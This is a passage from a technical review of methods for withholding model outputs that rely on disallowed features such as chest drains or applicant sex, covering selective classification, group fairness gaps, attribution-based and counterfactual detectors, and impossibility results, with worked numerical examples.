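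$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 films, and abstaining on the 200 least confident outputs removes 60 of those errors. Coverage is then 80%, and selective risk falls from 10% to 5% (40 errors on 800 films). A deployer can set a coverage level and minimize risk, or set a limit on risk and maximize coverage.

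To set the threshold for 80% coverage, the deployer runs the model on cases it did not train on and sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence. Training cases would give a misleading threshold, because the model may be unusually confident about examples it has learned. The deployer doesn't need to know the correct answers for this step, but does need them to cap the risk. Coverage on new cases will differ somewhat from the target. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) set thresholds for 80% coverage on one batch of bird pictures and applied them to another, and their classifiers answered between 77% and 82% of the new batch.

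The procedure works for any score, including the drop in a model's confidence after a gate paints a chest drain out of the image. The risk is harder to adapt, because for a gate that checks reasons it would be the share of released outputs that rely on disallowed features, and hardly any datasets have the labels to measure that.

### Why confidence misses a bad reason

Confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, and a shortcut makes correct answers more likely on familiar data. In the hospital archive, a drain is good evidence of a pneumothorax. A classifier that relies on drains can be *calibrated*, meaning that 91% of its outputs with a confidence of 0.91 are correct, so better estimates of uncertainty don't solve the problem. *Novelty rejection*, another kind of abstention, withholds outputs on inputs unlike the training data, but it doesn't solve the problem either,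 because films with drains resemble the training data.

A confidence threshold can release a wrong, tainted report while withholding a correct one. Suppose the pneumothorax classifier adds up evidence as log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance. In the invented case of the re-expanded lung, the lung contributes −0.66, which by itself would give a confidence of 0.34. The drain adds 2.98, bringing the total to 2.32 and the confidence to 0.91. Another patient has a small, untreated collapse and no drain, and the lung contributes 1.0, for a confidence of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.90, the hospital releases the first report, which is wrong and tainted. It withholds the second, which is correct and does not rely on the drain's absence, since adding a drain would only raise the confidence to 0.98.

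Sahoo and colleagues found this pattern in three real models that classify pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. Their main test set, Waterbirds, places cut-out photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of either type. They measured confidence by the *margin*, the gap between the scores of the two most likely classes. The margin distinguished birds on their usual background from birds on the other one with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.75. The AUROC was still 0.67 to 0.72 among correct answers alone, so even when the models identified a bird correctly, they were less confident if the background did not match.

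Sahoo and colleagues then put new backgrounds behind the same birds. Changing land to water, or the reverse, moved the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as changing to another background of the same type. Flaws in the composite pictures may explain some of this effect, but the result fits the comparison of unedited test images. Confidence responds to the shortcut, but it is highest when the shortcut supports the answer, which is the wrong direction for a gate.

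### Checking an explanation against a list

An alternative is to decide in advance which features an output should depend on and withhold outputs that don't match. Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, tried this with German traffic signs. Their network predicts the sign and also attributes such as its color, shape and symbols. The system rejects the prediction unless the attributes fit that sign and no other. In the version that predicts the sign and the attributes independently, the system rejected 15% of signs, and accuracy rose from 92.3% on all signs to 98.1% on those it accepted. But finding an octagon in the picture doesn't show that the network relied on it to answer "stop".

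Chen (2022), in *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier*, comes closer to checking what a classifier relied on. Chen asked crowd workers to name the objects that should identify a type of scene, used heat maps to estimate which objects a classifier had used, and trained a rejector to compare the two. The rejector caught confident errors, which a confidence threshold lets through. Its advantage over confidence was greatest when the classifier was poorly calibrated.

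REX, the rejector that Stradiotti and colleagues built, learns from labelled explanations. The explainer gives each input feature a relevance score, using a sampling method that approximates Shapley values. A small classifier then estimates the explanation's quality, and the system withholds the output if the estimate is below the threshold. To train the classifier, Stradiotti and colleagues labelled an explanation as high-quality only if it passed three tests:

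- It is not among the 10% least faithful. An explanation is faithful if changing the features it scores as relevant changes the output, and changing the others does not.
- It is not among the 10% least stable, meaning that repeated runs of the explainer give similar scores.
- It is plausible, meaning that it agrees with more than half of a list of features that ought or ought not to matter.

For two medical datasets, the lists used in the plausibility test were based on clinical guidelines and research. For three standard benchmarks, the lists contained features that should have no relevance, such as sex and race. A repeat of the experiment used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, instead of the lists to judge plausibility. The table gives REX's AUROC for separating high-quality from low-quality explanations.

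| What the model predicts | Plausibility from lists | Plausibility from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Sleeping or awake | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Gender, from features of a photo | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| High or low income | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Reoffending | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The highest figures are the least informative because REX largely had to learn a formula that a programmer could have applied directly. For income and reoffending, that formula computed the plausibility labels from the relevance scores of sex, race and similar features, and REX receives those same scores as input. When the labels came from the language model instead, the AUROC for reoffending fell from 0.99 to 0.70.

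The formula is also too lenient for a gate. The income list contains sex, race and native country. An explanation that gives sex a large score and the other two zero matches two-thirds of the list, so it counts as plausible. Yet it shows the reliance that a bank would want to block. A stricter formula would fix this, but the result would still depend on how accurate the relevance scores are.

On the sleep data, ranking outputs by the model's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.24, far below chance. The most confident outputs tended to have the worst explanations, so a confidence threshold would have withheld mostly the better-explained ones. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.76, almost as good as REX, but a deployer would have had to know in advance that confidence was misleading. On the income data, ranking by confidence gave 0.58, only slightly better than chance.

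Only one experiment used human judgments. Stradiotti and colleagues recruited 175 people who watch and play football, and showed them explanations for 1,050 predictions of whether a shot would score. Five people rated each explanation by how well it matched their own view of the shot. Removing careless participants and explanations with widely varying ratings left 718 explanations. REX reached an AUROC of 0.64 on these, compared with 0.46 for confidence. This is a modest result on the easier cases, where people agreed. The task also had no disallowed features, so the ratings measure whether an explanation seems sensible to a football fan.

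### Comparing similar people

Lenders and colleagues' system, IFAC, relies on its group rules and comparisons of similar people rather than a feature-by-feature explanation of the output.

The group rules are *association rules*, which IFAC finds in a validation set. A rule must cover at least 1% of the data and hold for at least 85% of the people it covers. The prediction must also reverse when the sensitive part of the description changes. For example, if most women of a certain age and occupation get a low-income prediction, most other people of that age and occupation must get a high-income one. A significance test removes rules that could easily be due to chance.

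The comparison, called *situation testing*, uses the ten most similar people in the favored group, here white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. The prediction counts as unfair if the share with a good outcome is more than 30 percentage points higher among the white men.

What happens next also depends on the classifier's confidence, with separate thresholds for predictions that look fair and predictions that look unfair.

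| | Confidence above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fair | Release | Withhold |
| Looks unfair | Withhold | Reverse |

In one example, the classifier predicts with 74% confidence that a woman in her sixties who works in sales has a low income. It makes that prediction for 90% of women of that age in sales but only 40% of the men. Two-thirds of the most similar white men have a high income, and none of the most similar people outside that group do. The prediction fails both tests, and its confidence is above the threshold for unfair predictions, so IFAC sends it to a reviewer along with these comparisons.

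The comparisons can also help a reviewer spot a mistaken flag. IFAC withheld low-income predictions for two Black women in management. Many of the white men similar to the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer could reasonably let her prediction stand. The white men similar to the second woman had the same education and hours as she did, which is a reason to overrule the classifier.

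IFAC reverses some predictions because its abstentions are limited. Suppose it must answer 800 of 1,000 cases. In the setting that Lenders and colleagues mainly used, IFAC uses its 200 abstentions on unfair predictions first. If 150 predictions look unfair, it withholds them all and uses the other 50 abstentions on uncertain predictions. If 300 look unfair, it withholds the 200 most confident and reverses the other 100. The argument for reversing them is that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong, but no person checks the reversals.

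IFAC considerably changed the error rates on the income data. The table below gives the results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. A false negative is a high earner whom the system predicts to be a low earner. Both abstaining systems aimed for 80% coverage.

| | No abstention | Abstaining on uncertainty | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
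| False-negative rate, white men | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| False-negative rate, Black women | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Gap between best and worst of six groups | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Abstaining on uncertainty produced the most accurate but least equal system. IFAC narrowed the gap partly by making more errors on white men. With XGBoost, another type of classifier, the gap was 0.33 without abstention, 0.65 with abstention on uncertainty and 0.29 with IFAC. The effects were weaker in a second dataset, on reoffending, where the random forest's gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.10 but XGBoost's stayed at 0.14. Lenders and colleagues attribute this to a situation test that was too strict. When they instead counted everyone covered by a rule as unfairly treated, the differences between groups did shrink for the random forest.

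None of this shows that the classifier relied on a disallowed feature in a particular case. IFAC does not inspect the classifier's internals or run it again with the person's sex changed. The situation test compares the prediction with the recorded outcomes of similar people, which in the income data are real incomes. If employers underpay women, a low-income prediction for a woman may be accurate and may depend only on her job and hours, yet still fail the test. That failure may be a good reason to send a pay decision to a person, but it reflects the labor market as much as the classifier.

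IFAC can also introduce the reliance it is meant to prevent. It needs each person's sex and race to apply its rules. If it reverses a woman's prediction because of a rule about women, it would have kept the same prediction for a man. The final output therefore relies on sex even if the classifier's prediction did not, which would be a serious problem for a US lender.

### Confirming one concept at a time

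A third approach builds the model so that people can inspect its reasons. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) splits the task between two models. The first estimates the probability that each of several human-readable concepts is present, and the second predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. In the paper's example, the first model estimates a 70% chance that a photograph of a skin lesion shows dots and a 30% chance that it shows irregular blood vessels. The estimated probability of melanoma is 62%, below the required 90%, so the system abstains. After an expert confirms that there are dots and no irregular vessels, the estimate rises to 95% and the system releases the diagnosis.

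The 62% has to reflect uncertainty about the concepts. If $q_k$ is the probability of concept $k$, the system runs the second model $f$ on every combination $c$ of present (1) and absent (0) concepts and takes the weighted average

$$\sum_{c} f(c) \prod_k q_k^{c_k} (1 - q_k)^{1 - c_k}.$$

Suppose there is only one concept, dots, and the second model predicts a melanoma probability of 0.80 if dots are present and 0.20 if they are absent. If there is a 70% chance of dots, the probability of melanoma is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62. Treating the dots as certain would have given 0.80.

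An expert's time is limited, so the system selects the concepts whose confirmation should change the prediction most. It scores each one by

$$q_k (1 - q_k)\,\bigl(f_{\text{present}} - f_{\text{absent}}\bigr)^2.$$

On a flycatcher identification task, with a required confidence of 95% and experts confirming 20% of the examples, this selection raised coverage from 63.5% to 84.6% compared with choosing at random. The method depends on concepts that a model can detect reliably. In a synthetic test with very noisy concepts, coverage never exceeded about 11% at any reported threshold, even with the experts' help.

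This approach is attractive for disallowed features because a hospital can leave "chest drain" off the list of concepts, so the second model never receives it directly. However, the concept detector still processes the whole film. If it was trained on the same archive, it might detect a visible lung edge whenever there is a drain. Expert confirmation would correct this, but the formula gives confident predictions low priority for review. A concept with a probability of 0.99 scores about 21 times lower than an equally influential one at 0.70, so a confident mistake is among the last things the expert sees. If the probabilities are calibrated, the safeguard guarantees a minimum accuracy on the released outputs, but it guarantees nothing about what the concept detector relied on.

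### Gaps between groups

IFAC's results on income illustrate a general problem with abstaining when a model is uncertain. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of abstention on five datasets with known shortcuts. In one, models looked for fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, and chest tubes were again a shortcut. On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more. But the group with the lowest accuracy did worse than it would have if the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers had been spread at random across groups.

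In a dataset of photographs where gender was a shortcut for predicting hair color, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more often. In a language task, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half of the cases, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

This happens because of how confidence is distributed within each group. Suppose every output has a signed confidence, positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong, so that abstaining removes the outputs nearest zero. Suppose also that these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, centered at 1.28 for a well-served group and at −0.25 for a badly served one. Without abstention, 90% of answers are correct in the first group and 40% in the second. If the model answers only when the signed confidence is at least 1 or at most −1, accuracy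 rises to 98% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. The model also answers 62% of cases in the first group but only 33% in the second. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including this one, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

They found that disparities between groups have to be addressed before models abstain. Training models to minimize the loss of the worst-served group made accuracy without abstention more equal, and abstaining then helped every group at similar rates. That training requires group labels, which many deployers don't have.

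Sahoo and colleagues later tried changing the confidence score instead. At 80% coverage on the bird pictures, the margin left the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below average coverage. Replacing it with the raw score of the most likely class cut that shortfall to between 4 and 6 points and raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. But on photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one of the three models, the change was no better than mixing random noise into the margin.

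The gaps are not inevitable. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that track what school pupils know. With a target abstention rate of 20%, the actual rates were 19–22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. Rates rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, which the study attributes to differences in difficulty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) predicts the worst effects where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Abstention can also help fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier that must decide every case cannot always meet some fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups.

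If a lender's model treats women unfairly, a gate that accurately blocks decisions based on disallowed features will withhold more decisions about women, and they will wait longer for an answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of *strategic abstention*, in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. Suspected bias would work equally well as an excuse, so a lender with such a gate should report coverage and waiting times for each group.

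## Attributions and counterfactual edits as detectors

The second premise of the argument for gating is that a signal available at decision time tracks reliance. Attributions are the first candidate because many deployers already compute them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, describes attributions as an increasingly common way to explain automated decisions in regulated fields. It also found that no single method was best in every setting, so a deployer can't choose one by reputation.

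### From an attribution to a score

A gate can turn an attribution into a score by adding up the part that falls on disallowed features. If $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for one output, and $D$ is the set of disallowed features, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in D} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j} |\phi_j|}.$$

For an X-ray, $D$ contains the pixels of the chest drain, which a separate detector has to find first.

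Suppose a lender's model adds 0.04 points for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 0.10 for every $1,000 of debt and adds 0.60 for men. The lender approves applicants who score zero or above. The average applicant earns $50,000 and owes $10,000, half of the applicants are men, and the average score is 0.40. In a model that adds up separate effects, a feature's Shapley value is its effect on an applicant's score minus its average effect across applicants. An income of $45,000 therefore has a Shapley value of 0.04 × (45 − 50) = −0.20, and being a woman has a Shapley value of 0 − 0.30 = −0.30.

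| Applicant | Income | Debt | Sex | Score | Share on sex | Score if sex is changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, earns $45,000, owes $12,000 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 (refuse) | 43% | 0.30 (approve) |
| Woman, earns $80,000, owes $25,000 | 1.20 | −1.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 (refuse) | 10% | 0.40 (approve) |
| Man, earns $52,000, owes $10,000 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.78 (approve) | 79% | 0.18 (approve) |

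With a threshold of 25%, the gate correctly flags the first refusal. It misses the second because income and debt have large effects that nearly cancel but still reduce sex's share of the attribution. It also wrongly flags the man's approval, since a woman with the same finances would have got the loan too. Using the raw attribution instead of the share would not help, because sex gets 0.30 in one direction or the other for every applicant, so any threshold would flag everybody or nobody. The attribution measures how far sex moved the score from the average, while reliance also depends on how close the score is to the cutoff.

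These numbers also depend on the reference. If the lender compares each woman with the average woman instead of the average applicant, sex contributes nothing to any woman's score. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices, and propose a checklist for reporting them.

### Heat-map monitors for driving

Researchers on self-driving cars were early to use heat maps to detect model failures automatically. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict a steering model's error from its heat maps. They counted errors above five degrees as unsafe. On gentle turns, the second network caught 42% of unsafe moments using heat maps and 18% using camera images. On the sharpest turns, it caught 68% with either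 input.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reduced each heat map to a single number. One version used the map's average intensity, and another used the reconstruction error of a network trained on maps from normal driving. Both set the threshold from normal driving alone, at whatever false-alarm rate the operator would tolerate. In a simulator, the monitor predicted up to 98% of more than 350 failures, as much as three seconds ahead.

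A gate could set its threshold in the same way, which is useful because examples of tainted outputs are scarce. But these monitors are designed to predict crashes. If a car always steered by a shortcut, it would produce the same kind of heat map on every trip, and the monitor would classify that map as normal. Measures of uncertainty are also a strong alternative to heat maps for predicting crashes. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared the two approaches. It found that deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms. A gate can't just use uncertainty instead, because models are often confident when they use a shortcut.

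### Running the model again

The last column of the loan table shows the simplest alternative to an attribution, which is to change the feature, run the model again and compare the outputs. For a field such as sex, this *rerun test* takes one extra run and establishes whether the model relied on the field, because the same comparison defines reliance.

Computing an attribution doesn't save work compared with making a counterfactual edit. With 20 inputs, an exact Shapley value for one feature involves 524,288 combinations of the others. SHAP, the most popular method based on Shapley values, uses approximations, but it still has to run most models on many altered copies of the loan application. A lender who can do that can also run the model on a copy with just one field changed.

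With images, editing adds noise. Weng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, then edited X-rays to add or remove pacemakers. When every enlarged heart in the training data had come with a pacemaker, the edit changed the classifier's confidence by 0.36 on average. When only half had, the pacemaker was no longer a useful clue, but the edit still changed confidence by 0.12. These increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so side effects of the editing are a more likely cause than a remaining shortcut. For rulers photographed beside skin lesions, the two figures were 0.19 and 0.09.

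An audit can average this noise out over many films, but a gate acts on a single film, so its threshold has to be above the noise and it will miss weak reliance. The image generator may also have learned the same correlation as the classifier, in which case it could remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by training the model that guides the edits only on diseased patients and confining each edit to a small area.

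Some features cannot be edited cleanly. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether gender could be predicted from parts of a photograph unrelated to the person's body. It reduced some photographs to an 8-by-8 grid of colors, blacked out the person in others, and replaced others with a list of the objects in them. The object lists were the most strongly associated with gender. Changing only the person therefore leaves clues to gender in the scene, but changing the scene as well alters much else. Attributions don't solve this problem, because it is unclear which pixels' attributions a gate should add up.

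### Models with planted shortcuts

Attributions might still be useful where a rerun is awkward, if they reliably pointed to the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or identified dog breeds. They planted the shortcuts themselves by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

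The researchers confirmed reliance by rerunning each model on edited images. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured how often the model switched to the class associated with it. They classified a model as relying on the signal if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

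They then compared heat maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For a known signal, they compared each map with an ideal one that put all the weight on the signal. The table gives the results for the tag across four attribution methods.

| Similarity to a map with all its weight on the tag | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
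| Normal model, shown the same tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The first row looks encouraging, but the second is a problem for a gate because the maps highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. For the simplest method on the dog photographs, the normal model's maps matched the ideal map better than those of the model that relied on the tag (0.76 versus 0.71). A gate that added up the weight on the tag would respond largely to whether the tag was present.

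To study unknown signals, Adebayo and colleagues imagined an engineer who has only images without the signal. They compared the two models' maps on such images, where high similarity would mean that nothing looked wrong. In the tag experiments, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for the fourth. The maps differed, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the image. All four methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

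TCAV, a different technique, raised fewer false alarms. It tests whether a model's output for a class is sensitive to a concept the user chose in advance. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Because it describes a whole class of inputs, it is better suited to auditing a model than to blocking individual outputs.

In the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, also rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for the model that relied on a shortcut.

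| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV results rejected the model. An automatic gate would not need people to notice the problem in a heat map, but it would still raise the false alarms shown in the first table.

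These results all date from 2022, and the models tested were extreme cases. But extreme reliance should be the easiest kind to detect, and gradient-based maps and SHAP are still standard methods.

### When the feature is missing

A heat map scores only what is in the input, so it cannot highlight a missing chest drain, even if the absence affected the output. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a classifier of animal pictures that had learned to use a planted patch. When the classifier mislabeled a picture without the patch, Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, did not reveal the cause. The paper's alternative traces the error to pixels in the training images. This can expose the patch but requires access to the training data, which a hospital that buys its classifier is unlikely to have.

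Text models show a similar asymmetry. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on movie reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 32,768 features, then made small edits to sentences. When they added a phrase that expressed a sentiment, attributions identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, barely above chance.

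If a patient has an untreated collapsed lung and no drain, a gate has to add a drain to the film and rerun the model to detect reliance on drains. This is possible in principle, but the gate would have to do it for every film.

### Two models with the same attribution

Better methods might correct some of these failures, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that others are not limited to particular methods.

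Suppose two lenders score applicants by sex and by whether they rent or own a home. The four groups are the same size, and both lenders approve applicants who score 0.55 or above.

| | Woman, rents | Man, rents | Woman, owns | Man, owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both models refuse a woman who rents. The first would have approved a man who rents, so its refusal relies on sex. The second ignores sex. But the woman's Shapley values are identical in the two models, so no threshold on them can distinguish the two refusals. In the first model, women average 0.65 and everybody averages 0.60, so sex contributes +0.05 if it is added first. If it is added after renting, it lowers the score from the renters' average of 0.55 to 0.50 and contributes −0.05. The mean of the two is zero, which is also the value for sex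 in the second model. Renting gets −0.10 in both.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for the reference inputs. A linear method's scores for a model made of separate parts are the sums of its scores for the parts. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual input.

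Two further assumptions are necessary. The range of possible models must be rich enough to include pairs like the two above, as it easily is for neural networks. The reference must also include inputs outside the region the question concerns, so that a model's behavior there can offset its behavior near the case at hand. Under these conditions, any rule that turns attributions into verdicts is no better than guessing in the worst case, because its worst-case detection rate is no higher than its worst-case false-positive rate. Detectors that Bilodeau and colleagues built from these methods also performed close to chance in their experiments.

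They recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model directly, which amounts to a rerun test. This can take many evaluations, about 20,000 in one of their examples, but a question about a field with two possible values takes only one.

### Replies and later tests

A worst-case theorem doesn't mean that attributions fail on every model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) works out when they fail and when they don't. It starts with all the models the user considers possible and keeps those that give the observed output. It defines an explanation as informative if it further narrows what the remaining models could predict for other cases.

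By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can fit any other set of cases and still produce the same SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited. Gradients are likewise informative only if they cannot change arbitrarily fast from one input to the next. These methods therefore help a lender with a small, simple model, but that lender may be able to read the role of sex directly from the model.

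Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for counterfactual explanations that merely give some input with a different outcome. This is less of a problem for the rerun test, because the gate only has to check how the model would have treated this applicant if she had been a man. One rerun reveals almost nothing about how a complex model treats other people, but the gate doesn't use it for that.

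Correlated features are a problem for attributions even in simple models. If "Mrs." and a woman's first name always appear together, an attribution method has no principled way to divide the credit between them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, with computer-checked theorems, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The order of two interchangeable cues is effectively random. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble.

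*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers another remedy in reply to Bilodeau and colleagues. It proves that one group of correlated features is enough to make feature-by-feature attribution fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. A gate could score all the cues to an applicant's sex as one group. But someone would have to list those cues, and the gate could use the same list to change them all and rerun the model.

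Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared attributions with the effects of interventions. They trained a small classifier to detect sentiment from GPT-2's internal features, then scored each feature's contribution to the classifier using SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. They also altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's next-word prediction toward "wonderful" or "awful". For the more complex of their two classifiers, the methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. SHAP scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the features' real effects, and no reliable correlation with their direction.

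Part of this mismatch may arise because the attributions explained the small classifier while the interventions tested GPT-2 itself. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. Still, the result is a warning to any deployer who plans to check one attribution method against another, since shared assumptions can make two methods agree.

### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

The most promising recent results come from combining generated edits with attribution. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) for classifiers that take an image and a text together. In the paper's opening illustration, a classifier diagnoses a collapsed lung because of a tube in the X-ray, although the accompanying report rules out a collapse. CMA attributes 86.8% of the diagnosis to the image, an unusual share for that classifier, and flags the diagnosis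 for review. When the tube is edited out, the classifier instead diagnoses fluid around the lung.

CMA first looks for small edits that change the prediction. One generator proposes changes to the image and another replaces sentences or lines of the text, while the classifier's scores guide the search. An edited image-text pair counts only if the prediction still changes after CMA repeatedly adds noise to the image and removes it. If no pair passes, CMA uses the best failed attempt and records that the search failed.

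It then scores the four combinations of original and edited image and text. Each score is the log-odds of the original prediction, written $L$ with a subscript for the unedited parts: $L_{\text{both}}$, $L_{\text{image}}$, $L_{\text{text}}$ or $L_{\text{neither}}$. The image contributes $L_{\text{image}} - L_{\text{neither}}$, and the text contributes $L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{neither}}$. The interaction between them is the total difference, $L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{neither}}$, minus these two contributions.

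Suppose the log-odds are 2.2 with the original image and text, 1.6 with only the image restored, −1.0 with only the text restored and −1.4 with neither. The image then contributes 3.0 (83% of the total), the text 0.4 (11%) and their interaction 0.2 (6%).

The image may be the best evidence in a case, so a large contribution from it isn't suspicious in itself. CMA therefore compares each new case's three contributions with those of a reference population of ordinary cases, and measures the distance from the new case to the 25th most similar one. It then calculates the share of reference cases that are at least as unusual by this measure. At a threshold of 0.10, it flags the new case if that share is about a tenth or less.

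Hasić and colleagues tested CMA on two datasets with planted shortcuts. One paired handwritten digits with short text records. A small mark in the corner of the image revealed the digit in 2% of cases, and a line naming a site did so in another 2%. The other, OpenI, consists of chest X-rays with reports. A hospital marker printed on the image indicated an abnormal X-ray in 6% of cases. The table gives the share of cases flagged at three thresholds.

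| Data | Shortcut | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits | Mark in the image | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Line in the text | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| Chest X-rays | None | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Chest X-rays | Marker in the image | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

At the 0.10 threshold, CMA caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. Its AUROC was 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates image, text and interaction but doesn't generate edits, scored 0.985 and 1.000. The generated edits therefore added almost nothing to detection, but they show a reviewer where to look. The edited area's overlap with the planted shortcut was 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match.

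Each test group had only 15 inputs for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, and Hasić and colleagues then removed shortcut cases in which the classifier had not followed the shortcut. Even with no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 18% for 15 clean inputs and 26% for 10 (at 95% confidence). They averaged over three runs of the search, but this does not add new inputs.

The planted shortcuts also suited the method. The X-ray classifier normally drew 71.7% of its attribution from the report, so a shortcut in the image changed the balance greatly, while a misleading phrase in the report might hardly have changed it. The shortcuts were also rare, with only four examples of each in the reference populations of 100 to 200 cases. A chest drain that appears in most of a hospital's pneumothorax films would be part of the normal pattern. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that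 CMA can miss common shortcuts and can flag legitimate cases that happen to be unusual.

CMA needs only a score for each possible answer, not access to the model's internals. Hasić and colleagues ran it on 47 dermatology cases through the commercial interface of Qwen3.8 Omni Flash. As the written descriptions got longer, the text's average share rose from 29.8% to 52.7%. A deployer who rents a model can therefore use CMA if the vendor returns the scores, but the experiment did not test whether CMA detects shortcuts in that setting.

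Generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU, and Hasić and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline audits. One GPU could check about 1,200 to 1,900 films a day. A radiology department where films wait more than an hour for a report could accept the delay, but a customer waiting for a chatbot's answer probably would not.

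## Written reasoning and activation probes as detectors

The rerun test is harder to apply to a language model than to a credit-scoring model. The gate has to find every disallowed cue in free text, change all of them without changing anything else, and rerun a large model, often many times because its answers vary randomly. But the model also produces activations and often a written chain of thought when it answers. A gate that could detect reliance from either would not need to edit the input or rerun the model.

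### Reading a chain of thought

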